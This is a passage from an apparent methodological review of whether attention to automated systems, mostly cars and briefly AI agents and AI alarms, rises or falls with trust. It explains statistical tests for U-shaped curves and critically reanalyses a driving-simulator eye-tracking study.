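Harder tracking reduced the share of time people spent looking at the engine gauges from 13% to 11%, and at the fuel display from 45% to 36%. (The thesis assigns the fuel figures to the opposite conditions, but the shares for the three displays would then add up to 102% in the harder condition.) People managed the fuel entirely by hand, so trust in automation cannot explain why they looked at it less. The fuel display lost at least as large a proportion of its share as the engine gauges did, so trust is hardly needed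 to explain the loss at the gauges either.

Trust also changed in only one of the two groups. Scores for performance-based trust fell from 45.5 with easy tracking to 40.4 with hard tracking among people who treated the tasks more equally, but did not change among those who gave priority to tracking. Yet the drop in looking at the gauges did not clearly differ between the groups. People can evidently look less at a system without losing trust in it, which is a problem for both accounts, although the comparison is imprecise with 17 people in each group. Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, the published version of this work, that the causal links between attention and trust "remain largely unknown".

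The effect of risk is also unclear. The title of the 2019 paper states that trust increases under high workload when risk is involved, but according to the 2022 paper's summary of the group's experiment on risk, high workload lowers performance-based trust only when people perceive high risk. Until someone resolves this contradiction, neither version is a good basis for predicting how busy operators will behave when risk is high.

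None of these workload experiments tested a curve. Sato's had only two levels of difficulty and two priorities.

### Automation in everyday use

Drivers in a simulator know that they cannot be hurt, but one experiment put 76 people in a real car on a test track. They supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes, until the vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal an object in their lane. Drivers with high trust generally responded later than drivers with low trust, or not at all, and only high-trust drivers crashed. This result supports the idea that trust delays responses outside the simulator. However, the experiment compared two categories of driver and measured their responses to a single emergency, rather than how often they looked at the road beforehand.

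Automatic parking lets researchers observe people using a product that is already on sale. In *Trust in Automated Parking Systems*, de Visser, Phillips and colleagues compared manual parking in a Tesla Model X with parking by the car's Autopark feature, in perpendicular and parallel spaces. They recorded whether people parked successfully, how long they took, how often they intervened, how much they trusted the feature and how they moved their eyes and head. In a second study, they surveyed owners of cars with automated parking. In *Trust and Distrust of Automated Parking in a Tesla Model X*, Tenhundfeld, de Visser and colleagues (2020) examined trust in automatic parking in the same model.

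The comparison between manual and automatic parking does not test for a curve, because it has only two conditions and they differ in who steers the car. Drivers have to look at the mirrors to steer when they park by hand, but look at them to supervise when they use Autopark. The difference in looking therefore indicates how much visual work the feature takes over, not how monitoring depends on trust. Testing the shape would require recording each driver's trust and glances over a series of automatic manoeuvres, starting with drivers wary enough to give low trust ratings.

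Much longer records can come from cars on ordinary roads, where a camera that watches the driver can log the length of every glance away from the road over months of partly automated driving. These records can show whether drivers look away for longer as they gain experience, and whether long glances become more common in heavy traffic. To learn how much the drivers trust the car, researchers also have to ask them. The glance data still need to be interpreted with some caution, as the Philadelphia crash showed.

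Experience is a poor proxy for trust because many other things change with it. Drivers learn which roads their car handles well, and software updates may make the car more reliable. Warnings may also teach drivers to glance up just often enough to avoid the next one. The people who keep using a system are also rarely representative of those who started. Suppose 50 wary drivers look away from the road 10% of the time and 50 trusting drivers do so 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. If 40 of the wary drivers stop using the automation within six months, the average among the remaining users rises to about 27%, even though no driver looks away more than before.

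Trust may not rise steadily with experience. Wong and colleagues describe a pattern in healthcare in which trust peaks after a few years of use. If drivers followed the same pattern, a graph of attention against months of use could have a peak or a dip even if attention fell in a straight line as trust rose.

Records from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks such as changing a company's software, raise a similar problem. An agent may ask for permission before each action, or the user may let it act without asking. The user can also interrupt the agent or open the files it has changed. Software can log all of these events, but they are different behaviours. Approving an action is closer to reliance than to monitoring, since a user can click "approve" without reading anything.

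In a hypothetical case, a new user named Lena approves 50 of an agent's actions one at a time, reading each for two seconds. A year later she lets the agent run without asking for approval, interrupts it twice when something looks wrong, and spends ten minutes reading the finished work. Her reading time has risen from 100 seconds to 600, even though her approvals have fallen from 50 to zero. Someone who counted only approvals might conclude that her oversight had collapsed. She may trust the agent more, or she may have learned that its mistakes are easier to spot in the finished work. A researcher could use logs to see how her checking changed and whether she still caught the agent's errors, but would have to ask her to rate her trust at several points during the year to relate the change to trust.

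### Whether people verify an AI's messages

Eye tracking can fill part of this gap because it records whether someone looked at the evidence before accepting an AI's suggestion. In *RelEYEance*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied people doing a monitoring task with AI-suggested alarms. In time-critical work such as watching for drones, people have to balance deciding quickly against verifying the AI's suggestions. Wu and colleagues call a suitable balance appropriate reliance, and they object to judging it only by whether the final decisions were correct.

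To illustrate their objection, suppose an AI's alarms are right 90% of the time. One person accepts every alarm without looking, and another carefully verifies each one. In about 35% of sessions with ten alarms, all ten will be right and the two people will have identical scores, but a record of their eye movements would immediately tell them apart.

Wu and colleagues found that gaze patterns related to verifying the AI's messages distinguished appropriate reliance from over-reliance and under-reliance, and that these patterns affected performance. In a second study, the resulting model could detect over- and under-reliance while people were working, so a system could use it to decide when to display a warning.

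Another eye-tracking experiment, *Evaluating the Effects of Consequences of Error on Trust in AI-Aided Task* (2025), had 35 participants and examined how the consequences of a mistake affect trust in AI. Changing the consequences creates the same difficulty as changing reliability, because a careful person should check more of the AI's output when mistakes have worse consequences, even if their trust in it is unchanged.

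Under-reliance, appropriate reliance and over-reliance are categories of behaviour, distinguished partly by verification. Using them as the three levels of trust needed to test for an inverted U would therefore mean plotting verification partly against itself. A proper test would need a separate trust rating from each person, taken before they knew how the alarms had turned out.

People with the least trust would be the most informative in such a test. Some might dismiss the AI's alarms without looking, while others might examine every alarm at length. Both groups rely on the AI too little, but the first would produce the rising side of an inverted U, and the second would produce a decline in attention starting at the lowest level of trust.

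## How a squared term tests for a curve

A researcher who has a trust rating and a measure of attention for each person can look for a bend by fitting a quadratic regression, which predicts attention from trust and from the square of trust:

attention = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*T*²

Here *T* is standardised trust, which is a person's trust rating minus the sample's average rating, divided by the standard deviation. Someone with average trust has a *T* of 0, and someone one standard deviation above the average has a *T* of 1. In a bell-shaped sample, about 95% of people have values between −2 and 2.

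### What the coefficients mean

The coefficient *b*₀ is the predicted attention at average trust, and *b*₁ is the slope of the curve at that point. The bend depends on *b*₂. At any level of trust, the slope is

slope = *b*₁ + 2*b*₂*T*

so it changes by 2*b*₂ with each extra standard deviation of trust. If *b*₂ is negative, the slope drops as trust rises. A rise in attention may then level off and become a fall, or a fall may become steeper.

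The curve changes direction where the slope is zero, at *T* = −*b*₁/(2*b*₂). Every quadratic curve has a turning point, but it may be at a level of trust that nobody in the sample reported. The table below gives two invented curves for the number of times drivers look at a display in ten minutes.

| *T* | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, 40 + 2*T* − 3*T*² | 24 | 35 | 40 | 39 | 32 |
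| Slope | +14 | +8 | +2 | −4 | −10 |
| Looks, 40 − 6*T* − *T*² | 48 | 45 | 40 | 33 | 24 |
| Slope | −2 | −4 | −6 | −8 | −10 |

The first curve is an inverted U that peaks at *T* = 0.33, slightly above average trust. The second is a steepening decline. Its turning point is at *T* = −3, below everyone in the sample, so attention falls across the whole range and falls faster at high trust. Both curves have a negative *b*₂, which could be highly significant in either case, so its sign and significance do not distinguish an inverted U from a steepening decline. The slopes are also identical at *T* = 2. The curves differ in direction only among the warier drivers, whose attention rises with trust on the first curve and falls on the second.

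For time to first fixation, which falls as attention rises, a peak in attention would produce a positive *b*₂.

Subtracting the average rating, or centring, changes *b*₁ but not the curve. Suppose that ratings on a seven-point scale average 4 and have a standard deviation of 1, so that *T* is the rating minus 4. In terms of the raw rating *R*, the second curve is 48 + 2*R* − *R*². Now *b*₁ is +2 instead of −6, because it is the slope at a rating of 0, which is not even on the scale. A reader who saw a positive linear term and a negative squared term might think that the curve was an inverted U. But *b*₂ is −1 in both versions, and they predict the same number of looks for every driver. (Dividing by a standard deviation other than 1 rescales *b*₂, but does not affect its significance or the curve.)

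### Testing the slope at both ends

Lind and Mehlum (2007) argue in *With or Without U?* that a significant squared term and a turning point within the range of the data are not enough to establish a U or an inverted U, though economists often treat them as enough. The turning point may be so close to the edge of the data that the curve might not really turn. Their test, published in a journal in 2010, examines the slope at each end of the range. For an inverted U, the slope must be significantly positive at the lowest value and significantly negative at the highest. Each slope gets an ordinary one-sided test, and the larger of the two p-values is the p-value for the inverted U.

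The standard error of the slope at *T* is

√(*s*₁² + 4*T*²*s*₂² + 4*Ts*₁₂)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of *b*₁ and *b*₂, and *s*₁₂ is their covariance. Suppose that *s*₁ is 0.8, *s*₂ is 0.4 and the covariance is zero. The standard error is then 1.79 at both ends of a range from −2 to 2. The next table applies the test to the two earlier curves and to a third that falls between them.

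| Curve | *b*₂ ÷ its standard error | Turning point | Slope at −2 | Slope at 2 | p for an inverted U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 + 2*T* − 3*T*² | −7.5 | 0.33 | +14 | −10 | < 0.001 |
| 40 − 3*T* − *T*² | −2.5 | −1.5 | +1 | −7 | 0.29 |
| 40 − 6*T* − *T*² | −2.5 | −3 | −2 | −10 | 0.87 |

The middle curve meets the usual standard, since its squared term is significant and its turning point is inside the range. But the slope at the lower end is +1, with a standard error of 1.79, so attention may not rise there.

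Many of the economists whose work Lind and Mehlum reviewed also checked that *b*₁ was significant. This check is unnecessary when the predictor has both negative and positive values, as standardised trust does, because a curve that peaked exactly at average trust would have a *b*₁ of zero.

The same test can be done with a confidence interval for the turning point. An inverted U is significant at the 5% level if the 90% interval lies entirely within the range of the data. Lind and Mehlum illustrate this with 232 observations of income and inequality from 29 countries. The squared term was 2.89 standard errors from zero (p-value about 0.004), but the p-value for the inverted U was 0.033. The curve sloped down only gently at the highest incomes, so the evidence for a downturn was weaker than the squared term suggested.

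### When the true curve is not quadratic

Lind and Mehlum's test allows for random error in the coefficients, but it still assumes that the true relationship is quadratic. Nelson and Simonsohn (2014), in *Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, point out that the test can therefore indicate an inverted U when the true relationship is *y* = log(*x*), which rises more and more slowly but never falls. A quadratic curve that bends enough to fit the steep part of a logarithm eventually has to turn down, because it cannot level off and stay level.

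The steepening decline in the first section's table, where looks fall from 20 to 2, causes the same problem at the other end of the scale. The best-fitting quadratic is never off by more than half a look, yet it rises until a rating of 1.4 before it falls. So slight a rise would usually not be significant in Lind and Mehlum's test with a small sample, but it may be with a large one. If looks at each rating had a standard deviation of 3, a study with 53 people at each rating, or 371 in total, would have about an even chance of finding a significant inverted U even though attention only falls.

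### The two-lines test

Nelson and Simonsohn proposed fitting two straight lines instead, one for low values of the predictor and one for high values. In an inverted U, the first slope is significantly positive and the second significantly negative. For the steepening decline above, split at a rating of 4, the slopes are −1.3 and −4.7 looks per point, so there is no peak. For the inverted U in the same table, they are +3.4 and −5.4.

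One published paper claimed that sports teams can have too much talent, and reported significant squared terms for both basketball and soccer. A retest with two lines found a significant downturn in basketball (p = 0.026) but not in soccer (p = 0.53).

That first version split the data at the peak of a fitted quadratic. When Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, compared ways of choosing the breakpoint in simulations, this turned out to be the least effective at detecting real U shapes. He replaced it with a procedure that he named "Robin Hood" because it strengthens the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. His program, *Two-Lines Test of U-Shapes*, works as follows when it looks for an inverted U:

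1. It fits a flexible curve and finds the highest point in the middle 80% of the data.
2. It marks the flat region around that point, where the curve is within one standard error of the maximum.
3. It splits the data at the median of the flat region, fits a separate line to each side without requiring the two to meet, and measures how strong the evidence is for each slope.
4. It moves the breakpoint towards the stronger line, so that the weaker line covers more data, and fits both lines again.

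For example, if the first slope is 6 standard errors from zero and the second is 2, the new breakpoint is at the 25th percentile of the people in the flat region, because 2/(6 + 2) = 0.25.

Simonsohn's published article, *Two Lines* (2018), reports that quadratic regression produces false positives up to 100% of the time in some scenarios, including when the true relationship is logarithmic. His 2017 simulations used Lind and Mehlum's stricter test, which requires more than a significant squared term. These cases were chosen to be difficult, and they do not show that most published U shapes are false. Lind and Mehlum thought most of the economic studies they reviewed were fairly sound.

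The two-lines test has also needed corrections. In 2017 a reader, Yair Heller, found a case where it gave false positives about 20% of the time because the data were noisier on one side of the breakpoint than on the other. Simonsohn corrected this by using robust standard errors, which do not assume equal noise throughout. The correction matters for gaze data, since trusting drivers may differ from one another more than wary drivers do. The journal published a *Corrigendum* to the article in 2019. Researchers should use the current program, which Simonsohn updated in December 2025, rather than rebuild the test from older descriptions.

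### Splines, hinges and other flexible curves

Some statisticians dislike the two-lines test because two disconnected lines describe most relationships poorly. Attention, for example, is unlikely to jump at a particular trust rating. These statisticians would rather fit a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces that join smoothly. Simonsohn agrees that a spline is better for showing what the data look like, but says his lines are only meant to estimate the average slope on each side, and that forcing them to meet can cause many false positives. He also objects that a spline's shape depends on how much the researcher smooths it, and that it doesn't test whether the whole relationship is U-shaped.

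His point about smoothing is fair, but formal tests based on flexible curves exist. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, measures how much a curve must be smoothed before it has at most one turning point of the expected kind. A curve that only rises or only falls also meets this condition, so showing a peak requires a further test. Komarova and Hidalgo (2019), in *Testing Nonparametric Shape Restrictions*, use splines to test many shapes, including a steady decline. For trust and attention, a steady decline is the natural hypothesis to test, because rejecting it would mean that attention rises somewhere as trust increases.

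*Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025) uses a simpler alternative, the hinge, which is a smooth curve joining two straight lines whose slopes are each determined by the data. Unlike a quadratic, it can fall and then level off, fall faster, or change direction.

The reanalysis applied this curve to data from an influential 2005 economics paper, which had used a squared term to argue that innovation peaks at moderate competition. The data covered 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. After adjustment for differences between industries, the slope on the right side of the hinge was negative in all 4,000 simulated draws from the fitted model. Nelson and Simonsohn had also found a significant downturn in these data by fitting two lines. A quadratic can therefore lead to the right conclusion, though the reanalysis describes the original researchers as somewhat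 lucky that theirs did.

### AI use and creativity

A recent dispute about AI and creativity shows how a squared term can mislead. In *Unlocking creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, Huang (2025) reports, based on two experiments and a survey, that people are most creative when they use AI a moderate amount. In the survey, 188 creative workers rated how much they used AI at work on a seven-point scale, and their supervisors rated their creativity a week later. The squared term was significant and negative, which Huang interpreted as an inverted U.

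Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, argues that the survey does not show a downturn. He added a confidence band to the fitted curve, and it was wide enough to include a steady rise. The two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

Simonsohn traces the apparent downturn to workers who hardly used AI. About 38% of the sample scored between 1 and 2 on AI use, and fewer than 10% scored between 6 and 7. Creativity rose steeply among the low scorers and then levelled off. To fit this pattern, the quadratic had to bend sharply at the low end, which made it come down at the high end. When he removed everyone who scored below 2, the downturn disappeared, even though all the heavy users were still in the data. He also kept the real AI scores and invented creativity scores that always rose with AI use. When the initial rise was steep enough, the fitted quadratic still turned down.

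The significance of the squared term also depended on the other variables in the regression. The term was not significant without control variables (p = 0.14). According to the supplement to *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence*, it was only marginally significant when the controls included trust in AI (p = 0.07), which had a correlation of 0.79 with AI use. It was clearly significant when the outcome was supervisors' ratings of the work's originality and practicality (p = 0.004), but changing the outcome does not solve the problem of fitting a quadratic to a relationship that may level off.

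Simonsohn's case against the survey is convincing, but it does not apply to the two experiments. Both assigned people to use ChatGPT no more than once, four to six times, or at least nine times while they developed a business idea. In the larger experiment, two judges' creativity scores averaged 2.62, 3.09 and 2.68 for these groups, in that order, and the middle group scored significantly higher than each of the others. Most experiments on trust and monitoring lack this direct comparison of three levels.

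### Problems with trust data

Few people in a typical trust study have extreme ratings. In a bell-shaped sample of 60, only one or two would have a *T* below −2, so the fitted slope there depends mostly on people with more moderate trust. Kostyshak explains that least squares, the usual way to fit a regression, follows the data closely where there are many observations and may fit badly where there are few. In one of his simulations, 95% of the observations are in the lower 60% of the range, and the fitted quadratic is U-shaped even though the true curve always falls.

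A single unusual person can have a large effect for the same reason. Suppose nine drivers rate their trust at 4, 5 or 6, three at each rating, and look at a display 14, 11 and 8 times respectively, which is a straight decline. A tenth driver rates his trust at 1 but looks only 5 times, perhaps because he is ignoring the automation. Adding him turns the fitted curve into an inverted U that peaks at 3.7, a level of trust that none of the ten reported. Low trust may really have reduced his attention, but one driver is too little evidence for a general pattern. Researchers should report whether the result holds without such cases.

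The limits of the measurement scales can also bend the curve. If attention is the share of time spent looking at the road, low-trust drivers who already look at it almost constantly have little room to look more, so the curve will be flatter at low trust. Trust ratings also have a maximum. Suppose the number of looks is 30 minus three times a driver's true trust, and drivers whose true trust is 7, 8 or 9 all choose 7, the highest rating. They look 9, 6 and 3 times, for an average of 6. Drivers with a rating of 6 look 12 times, so looks appear to fall by six between the last two ratings, although they fall by only three for each point of true trust. Both effects make *b*₂ negative even though the curve has no peak.

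The spacing of ratings is another reason to be cautious about a bend. The difference in trust between ratings of 6 and 7 may be larger than that between 4 and 5, and stretching or compressing parts of the scale can make a straight decline steepen or flatten. It cannot create a peak, because it changes the gaps between people's ratings but not their order. A convincing peak would therefore be stronger evidence than a bend, even if the ratings are unevenly spaced.

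Ratings from a single question contain random error, which affects the squared term more than the linear term. If 70% of the variation in a bell-shaped set of ratings is real, only about 49% (0.7²) of the variation in their squares will be real. Averaging the answers to several questions reduces this error and allows more than seven possible values.

Even without measurement error, a curve is hard to detect. If the squared term accounts for 2% of the variation in attention that the linear term leaves unexplained, a study of 60 people has about a 20% chance of finding it significant. Raising that chance to 80% takes nearly 400 people. If the trust ratings are half as spread out, a study needs about sixteen times as many people to measure the same curve equally well. A non-significant squared term in a small study is therefore weak evidence for a straight line.

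Some researchers avoid the squared term by dividing people into low-, medium- and high-trust groups. Kostyshak warns that the boundaries are usually arbitrary and that the method treats everyone within a group as equivalent. He also warns that curves in other variables can be mistaken for a curve in the variable of interest. For example, if attention peaks at a moderate level of driving experience and experienced drivers trust the car more, a regression with only a linear term for experience may make the peak look like an effect of trust.

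Poisson regression, a standard method for counts such as glances, assumes that the variance equals the average, but real counts often vary more. In the reanalysis of competition and innovation, before any adjustment for industry, correcting for this extra variation raised the standard error of the squared term from 29 to 95. The estimate stayed at −88, so a clearly significant result became statistically indistinguishable from zero.

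Eye-tracking studies also produce many outcomes. Three measures of attention for each of six areas would make 18 tests of a squared term. If the tests were independent and trust had no effect, the chance of at least one result below p = 0.05 would be about 60%. A simple correction would require p < 0.0028 for each test. In practice the tests are related, partly because a larger share of looking time for one area leaves less for the others. A peak in attention to the road may therefore force a dip in attention elsewhere, and the two would not be independent findings.

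### Trust and capability together

To find out whether attention depends on trust itself or on its mismatch with capability, a researcher can vary capability, *C*, and include it in the regression:

attention = *a*₀ + *a*₁*T* + *a*₂*C* + *a*₃*T*² + *a*₄*TC* + *a*₅*C*²

Organisational psychologists use this kind of model, often under the name response surface analysis, to study how well people fit their jobs.

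If attention depends only on trust, every term containing *C* should be zero. Suppose instead that attention is highest when trust matches capability, and that the number of looks is 40 − 3(*T* − *C*)². Multiplying this out gives 40 − 3*T*² + 6*TC* − 3*C*², so *a*₃ and *a*₅ are equal and *a*₄ is −2 times either of them. If mismatch had a straight-line effect, *a*₁ and *a*₂ would be equal in size and opposite in sign.

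The next table shows the invented curve for three cars. Trust is the driver's estimate of how often the car performs correctly, and capability is how often it actually does. The formula measures both in steps of ten percentage points above or below 80%.

| True reliability | Estimate 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 37 | 40 | 37 | 28 | 13 |
| 80% | 28 | 37 | 40 | 37 | 28 |
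| 90% | 13 | 28 | 37 | 40 | 37 |

The peak moves with the car's true reliability. If attention depended only on trust, all three rows would peak at the same estimate. A study that used only the 80% car could not distinguish an effect of trust from an effect of the mismatch between trust and reliability. In the regression, the peak moves by −*a*₄/(2*a*₃) for each unit of capability. This value is 1 if only mismatch matters and 0 if only trust does.

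Real results may well fall between the two. Under the simple checking rule described earlier, people with calibrated trust would check a 70% reliable car more often than a 90% reliable one. Attention would change with capability even when trust matched capability, and *a*₁ + *a*₂ would be negative rather than zero. A peak that moved with capability would still suggest that mismatch affects attention.

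Trust and capability must be on a common scale, with the same units and zero point, or *T* − *C* has no meaning. Standardising each separately, as researchers normally do for a quadratic in trust alone, would remove that common scale. Suppose that three cars are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, and that drivers estimate 80%, 90% and 100%. Every driver overestimates the car by 20 points, but the standardised estimates match the standardised true figures, so the overtrust disappears. Subtracting the same reference value, such as 80%, from both keeps the 20-point difference. A seven-point trust rating would first need a defensible conversion into expected reliability.

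The study must also include at least three levels of capability to estimate *a*₅. If every driver's trust follows capability closely, *T*², *TC* and *C*² are almost identical, and the regression cannot separate their effects. Researchers therefore need some drivers who trust a poor car and others who distrust a good one. They could create these groups by varying what they tell drivers about the car independently of how often it fails.

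## A driving-simulator study that tested squared trust

Cai and colleagues expected attention to shift faster at high trust, so they added a squared trust term to their regressions. They published the coefficients, so readers can work out the shape of each curve and compare it with their description. The figures below come from their February 2026 preprint, which came out three months before the article appeared in the journal *Human Factors*.

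### The drive and the measurements

Participants sat in a real Peugeot 308 with its engine removed, facing a 180-degree screen. The experiment took place in eastern France. Forty people started it and 34 completed it, 19 women and 15 men with an average age of 33. The simulated car had Level 3 automation, meaning it could drive itself in some conditions but might prompt the driver to take over.

Drivers first steered along a country road themselves. When a tablet announced that automation was available, they switched it on. The route included roadworks, a motorway and a traffic jam, and the car prompted drivers to intervene several times. Drivers took control by steering or pressing a pedal.

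The analysis divides the drive into four modes: automation, manual driving, and two transitions between the driver and the car, called handover and takeover. The paper describes both transitions as returning control to the driver, but a tablet button for "taking over or handing over" suggests that the driver gives control to the car in a handover.

Eye-tracking glasses recorded gaze 50 times a second. The researchers marked ten areas of interest, then merged them into four: the tablet, the speedometer, the central mirror and the "environment", which covers everything in the windscreen area. Looking at the landscape therefore counts the same as watching the traffic ahead.

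After the drive, participants rated their trust in "the system" from 1 to 7. Cai and colleagues standardised this single rating and used it and its square to predict fixation duration, fixation count and time to first fixation for each area and mode.

### The case for an accelerating shift

The hypothesis is plausible because a driver who trusts the car has less reason to check the mirror or speedometer and can look at something else instead. If a little extra trust hardly affects a wary driver but leads a confident one to stop checking, attention will shift faster as trust grows. Cai and colleagues conclude that higher trust reduced attention to monitoring and increased attention to secondary tasks such as the tablet, and that these effects were stronger at high trust.

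The best evidence for this is the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet:

| Mode | Linear term (*b*₁) | Squared term (*b*₂) | p for squared term | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.027 | −0.06 |
| Handover | 3.08 | 2.68 | 0.002 | −0.57 |
| Takeover | 1.85 | 2.03 | 0.026 | −0.46 |

All three squared terms are positive and significant. In manual driving, where trust in the automation should matter least, the squared term is only 0.03 (p = 0.66). Among drivers with above-average trust, the three curves rise at an increasing rate. The handover slope is 3.08 at average trust and 8.44 one standard deviation above it.

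The coefficients are hard to compare in size between modes. The researchers call them standardised, but a value like 3.08 would be implausible if they had standardised looking time as well as trust. They also took logarithms of the most skewed measures but did not list them. The handover and takeover figures may be in percentage points and the automation figures on a logarithmic scale, so the handover effect is not necessarily fifteen times as strong as the automation effect. The turning points, −*b*₁/(2*b*₂), do not depend on the units.

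### The fitted curves are U-shaped

A positive squared term means the slope increases with trust, but time spent looking at the tablet doesn't necessarily increase across the whole range of trust. The next table shows how much more or less time drivers are predicted to spend looking at the tablet than a driver with average trust in the same mode.

| Standardised trust | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
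|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Handover | 1.41 | −0.40 | −0.87 | 0 | 2.21 | 5.76 | 10.65 |
| Takeover | 1.79 | 0.18 | −0.42 | 0 | 1.43 | 3.88 | 7.34 |

For automation, Cai and colleagues write that "as trust increased, fixation duration also increased", with a stronger effect at higher trust. But their coefficients give an almost symmetrical curve, so drivers with low trust and drivers with high trust both look at the tablet more than drivers with average trust do. The paper's description is more accurate for handovers, where the curve falls slightly and then climbs steeply.

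Time to first fixation on the tablet shows the same pattern. In automation mode the linear term was −0.01 and the squared term −0.22 (p = 0.002), which puts the turning point at −0.02. Drivers with average trust took the longest to look at the tablet, and those with lower or higher trust looked sooner. The paper reports only that the delay shortened as trust increased.

These curves turn within the sample only if some drivers' trust was below the turning points. The paper gives no mean, standard deviation or range for the ratings, but its other figures allow a rough reconstruction. Let *t*₁ and *t*₂ be the t-values of the linear and squared terms, *r* the correlation between trust and its square, and *d* the number of drivers minus three. Then

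*dR*²/(1 − *R*²) = (*t*₁² + *t*₂² + 2*rt*₁*t*₂)/(1 − *r*²)

For time on the tablet during handovers, *R*² is 0.344 and the t-values are 3.13 and 3.49. The published p-values suggest that about 31 drivers contributed to this regression, which makes *r* about −0.5. The other tablet regressions fit a similar value. (The paper labels its *R*² values as adjusted, but they must be ordinary ones, because adjusted values would be negative for the weakest regressions and none of them is.)

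A correlation of −0.5 means that the ratings had a longer tail at the low end than at the high end. The ratio of the two standard errors shows how much squared trust varied. Together, the correlation and the ratio imply that the least trusting driver was at least about 1.3 standard deviations below average, so the data extend below all three turning points.

The reconstruction also provides the covariance needed for Lind and Mehlum's test of the slope at each end. The table gives the slope divided by its standard error at 1.3 standard deviations below and above average trust. A slope is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level if this value is at least about 1.7 in the right direction.

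| Mode | Slope ÷ standard error at −1.3 | Slope ÷ standard error at 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | −2.6 | 1.9 |
| Handover | −2.2 | 3.8 |
| Takeover | −1.8 | 2.4 |

All three curves qualify as U-shaped if the highest ratings reached about 1.3, without correcting for the number of tests. In automation mode, Cai and colleagues emphasise the rise in looking when trust is high, but the evidence for the fall when trust is low is slightly stronger.

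The test still assumes that the true relationship is quadratic. Suppose instead that looking stays constant until trust is one standard deviation above average, then rises in a straight line. If trust ratings were normally distributed, the best-fitting quadratic would turn at about −0.66, close to the handover result, even though wary drivers would look no more than average ones. The automation curve is harder to explain this way, because the rise would have to begin far above anyone's trust rating to produce a turning point of −0.06.

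Three or four drivers could also have produced the left side of the curve, since the sample had about 32 people and a long tail of low trust scores.

### What looking at the tablet measures

The information on the tablet included a rating of the car's perception as excellent, medium or poor. A careful supervisor would want to check this rating, because a car that perceives its surroundings poorly is more likely to need help.

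Participants had no film, game or other non-driving task. Cai and colleagues present this as a distinctive feature of the experiment, because participants had to stay focused on driving even while the car drove itself. Yet when they interpret the effect of trust, they group the tablet with secondary tasks. Their practical advice instead treats the tablet as a driving aid, since they recommend adding explanations of the car's actions to it, and perhaps a view of the traffic behind. In the published abstract, they use the neutral term "center stack".

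The interpretation of the U-shaped curve depends on whether looking at the tablet was monitoring or distraction. If it was monitoring, drivers with average trust monitored least, which is the opposite of an inverted U. If it was distraction, drivers with average trust were the least distracted and may have been the most attentive to driving, which would support an inverted U.

Under the distraction reading, drivers with average trust should have spent more time looking at the road. The results for the environment show no sign of this. The squared terms for fixation duration were 1.83 in automation, 0.53 in handover, 1.82 in manual driving and −0.12 in takeover, with p-values from 0.48 to 0.97. Three of the four are positive, whereas a peak requires a negative term. Merging the road with the landscape may have hidden an effect, but the monitoring reading is still more natural given what the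 tablet displayed.

How much drivers look at the tablet during handovers and takeovers may have little to do with trust. The share of time they spent looking at it was about five times as large in these modes as in automation, which is unsurprising because the tablet was giving them instructions. In *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2022) found that the 30 people they observed on public roads also looked away from the road towards the instrument cluster when asked to take over. A driver who takes longer to read a message or find a button will score higher on tablet attention without being more distracted.

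The automation results are therefore the most relevant to monitoring. Even in those results, high-trust and low-trust drivers may have had different reasons for looking. Wary drivers could have been checking for trouble, while others may have come to trust the car because the tablet kept them informed. Participants rated their trust only after the drive, so the second group's looking may have raised their trust rather than resulted from it.

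### The road, speedometer and mirror

The other half of the hypothesis was that trusting drivers would pay less attention to the speedometer and mirror. Neither the linear nor the squared trust term was significant for any measure of attention to the speedometer or the environment in any mode. All four linear terms for the share of time spent looking at the environment were positive, so if anything, trusting drivers looked through the windscreen slightly more.

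The only significant result for the mirror was that drivers with more trust took longer to first look at it in automation mode (*b*₁ = 0.24, p = 0.023). The squared term was small and not significant, so there is no evidence of a curved relationship. Trust did not reliably predict how long or how often drivers looked at the mirror in that mode, and a late first look is weak evidence of reduced monitoring if the total amount of looking is unchanged.

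Cai and colleagues nevertheless conclude that attention to areas such as the speedometer and mirror fell as trust rose in the automation, handover and takeover modes. They report no regressions for the mirror in handover or takeover. They also write that trusting drivers looked at secondary tasks sooner in those two modes, but none of the corresponding regression terms for the tablet was significant (p-values between 0.27 and 0.85).

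### Six significant results out of 39

The three sets of regressions contain 39 squared terms, of which six have a p-value below 0.05:

| Tablet measure | Mode | Squared term | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation duration | Automation | 0.18 | 0.027 |
| Fixation duration | Handover | 2.68 | 0.002 |
| Fixation duration | Takeover | 2.03 | 0.026 |
| Fixation count | Automation | 0.01 | 0.033 |
| Fixation count | Handover | 0.04 | 0.033 |
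| Time to first fixation | Automation | −0.22 | 0.002 |

If trust had no curved effect, about two of the 39 tests would be significant by chance. Six or more would be significant only about 1% of the time if the tests were independent. The tests are not independent, because they all use the same trust ratings. Drivers who spend longer on the tablet also usually look at it more often, so the count results partly repeat the duration results.

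A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Correcting for all 39 tests gives a threshold of 0.0013, and no p-value is below it. Correcting for only the 12 tablet tests gives 0.0042, and fixation duration in handover and time to first fixation in automation both meet that threshold. The narrower correction is defensible because the hypothesis, set in advance, was about the tablet. But the hypothesis was that looking would increase with trust, so the U-shape was not predicted.

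The study probably also overestimates the significant effects. With about 32 drivers, a squared term has to account for roughly 13% of the variation left by the linear term to reach p < 0.05. Smaller effects usually go undetected, and when one does reach significance, its estimate tends to be too large. Cai and colleagues calculated that they needed 26 people, but that calculation was for comparing two conditions across seven events in the drive, which is much easier than estimating a curve across trust ratings.

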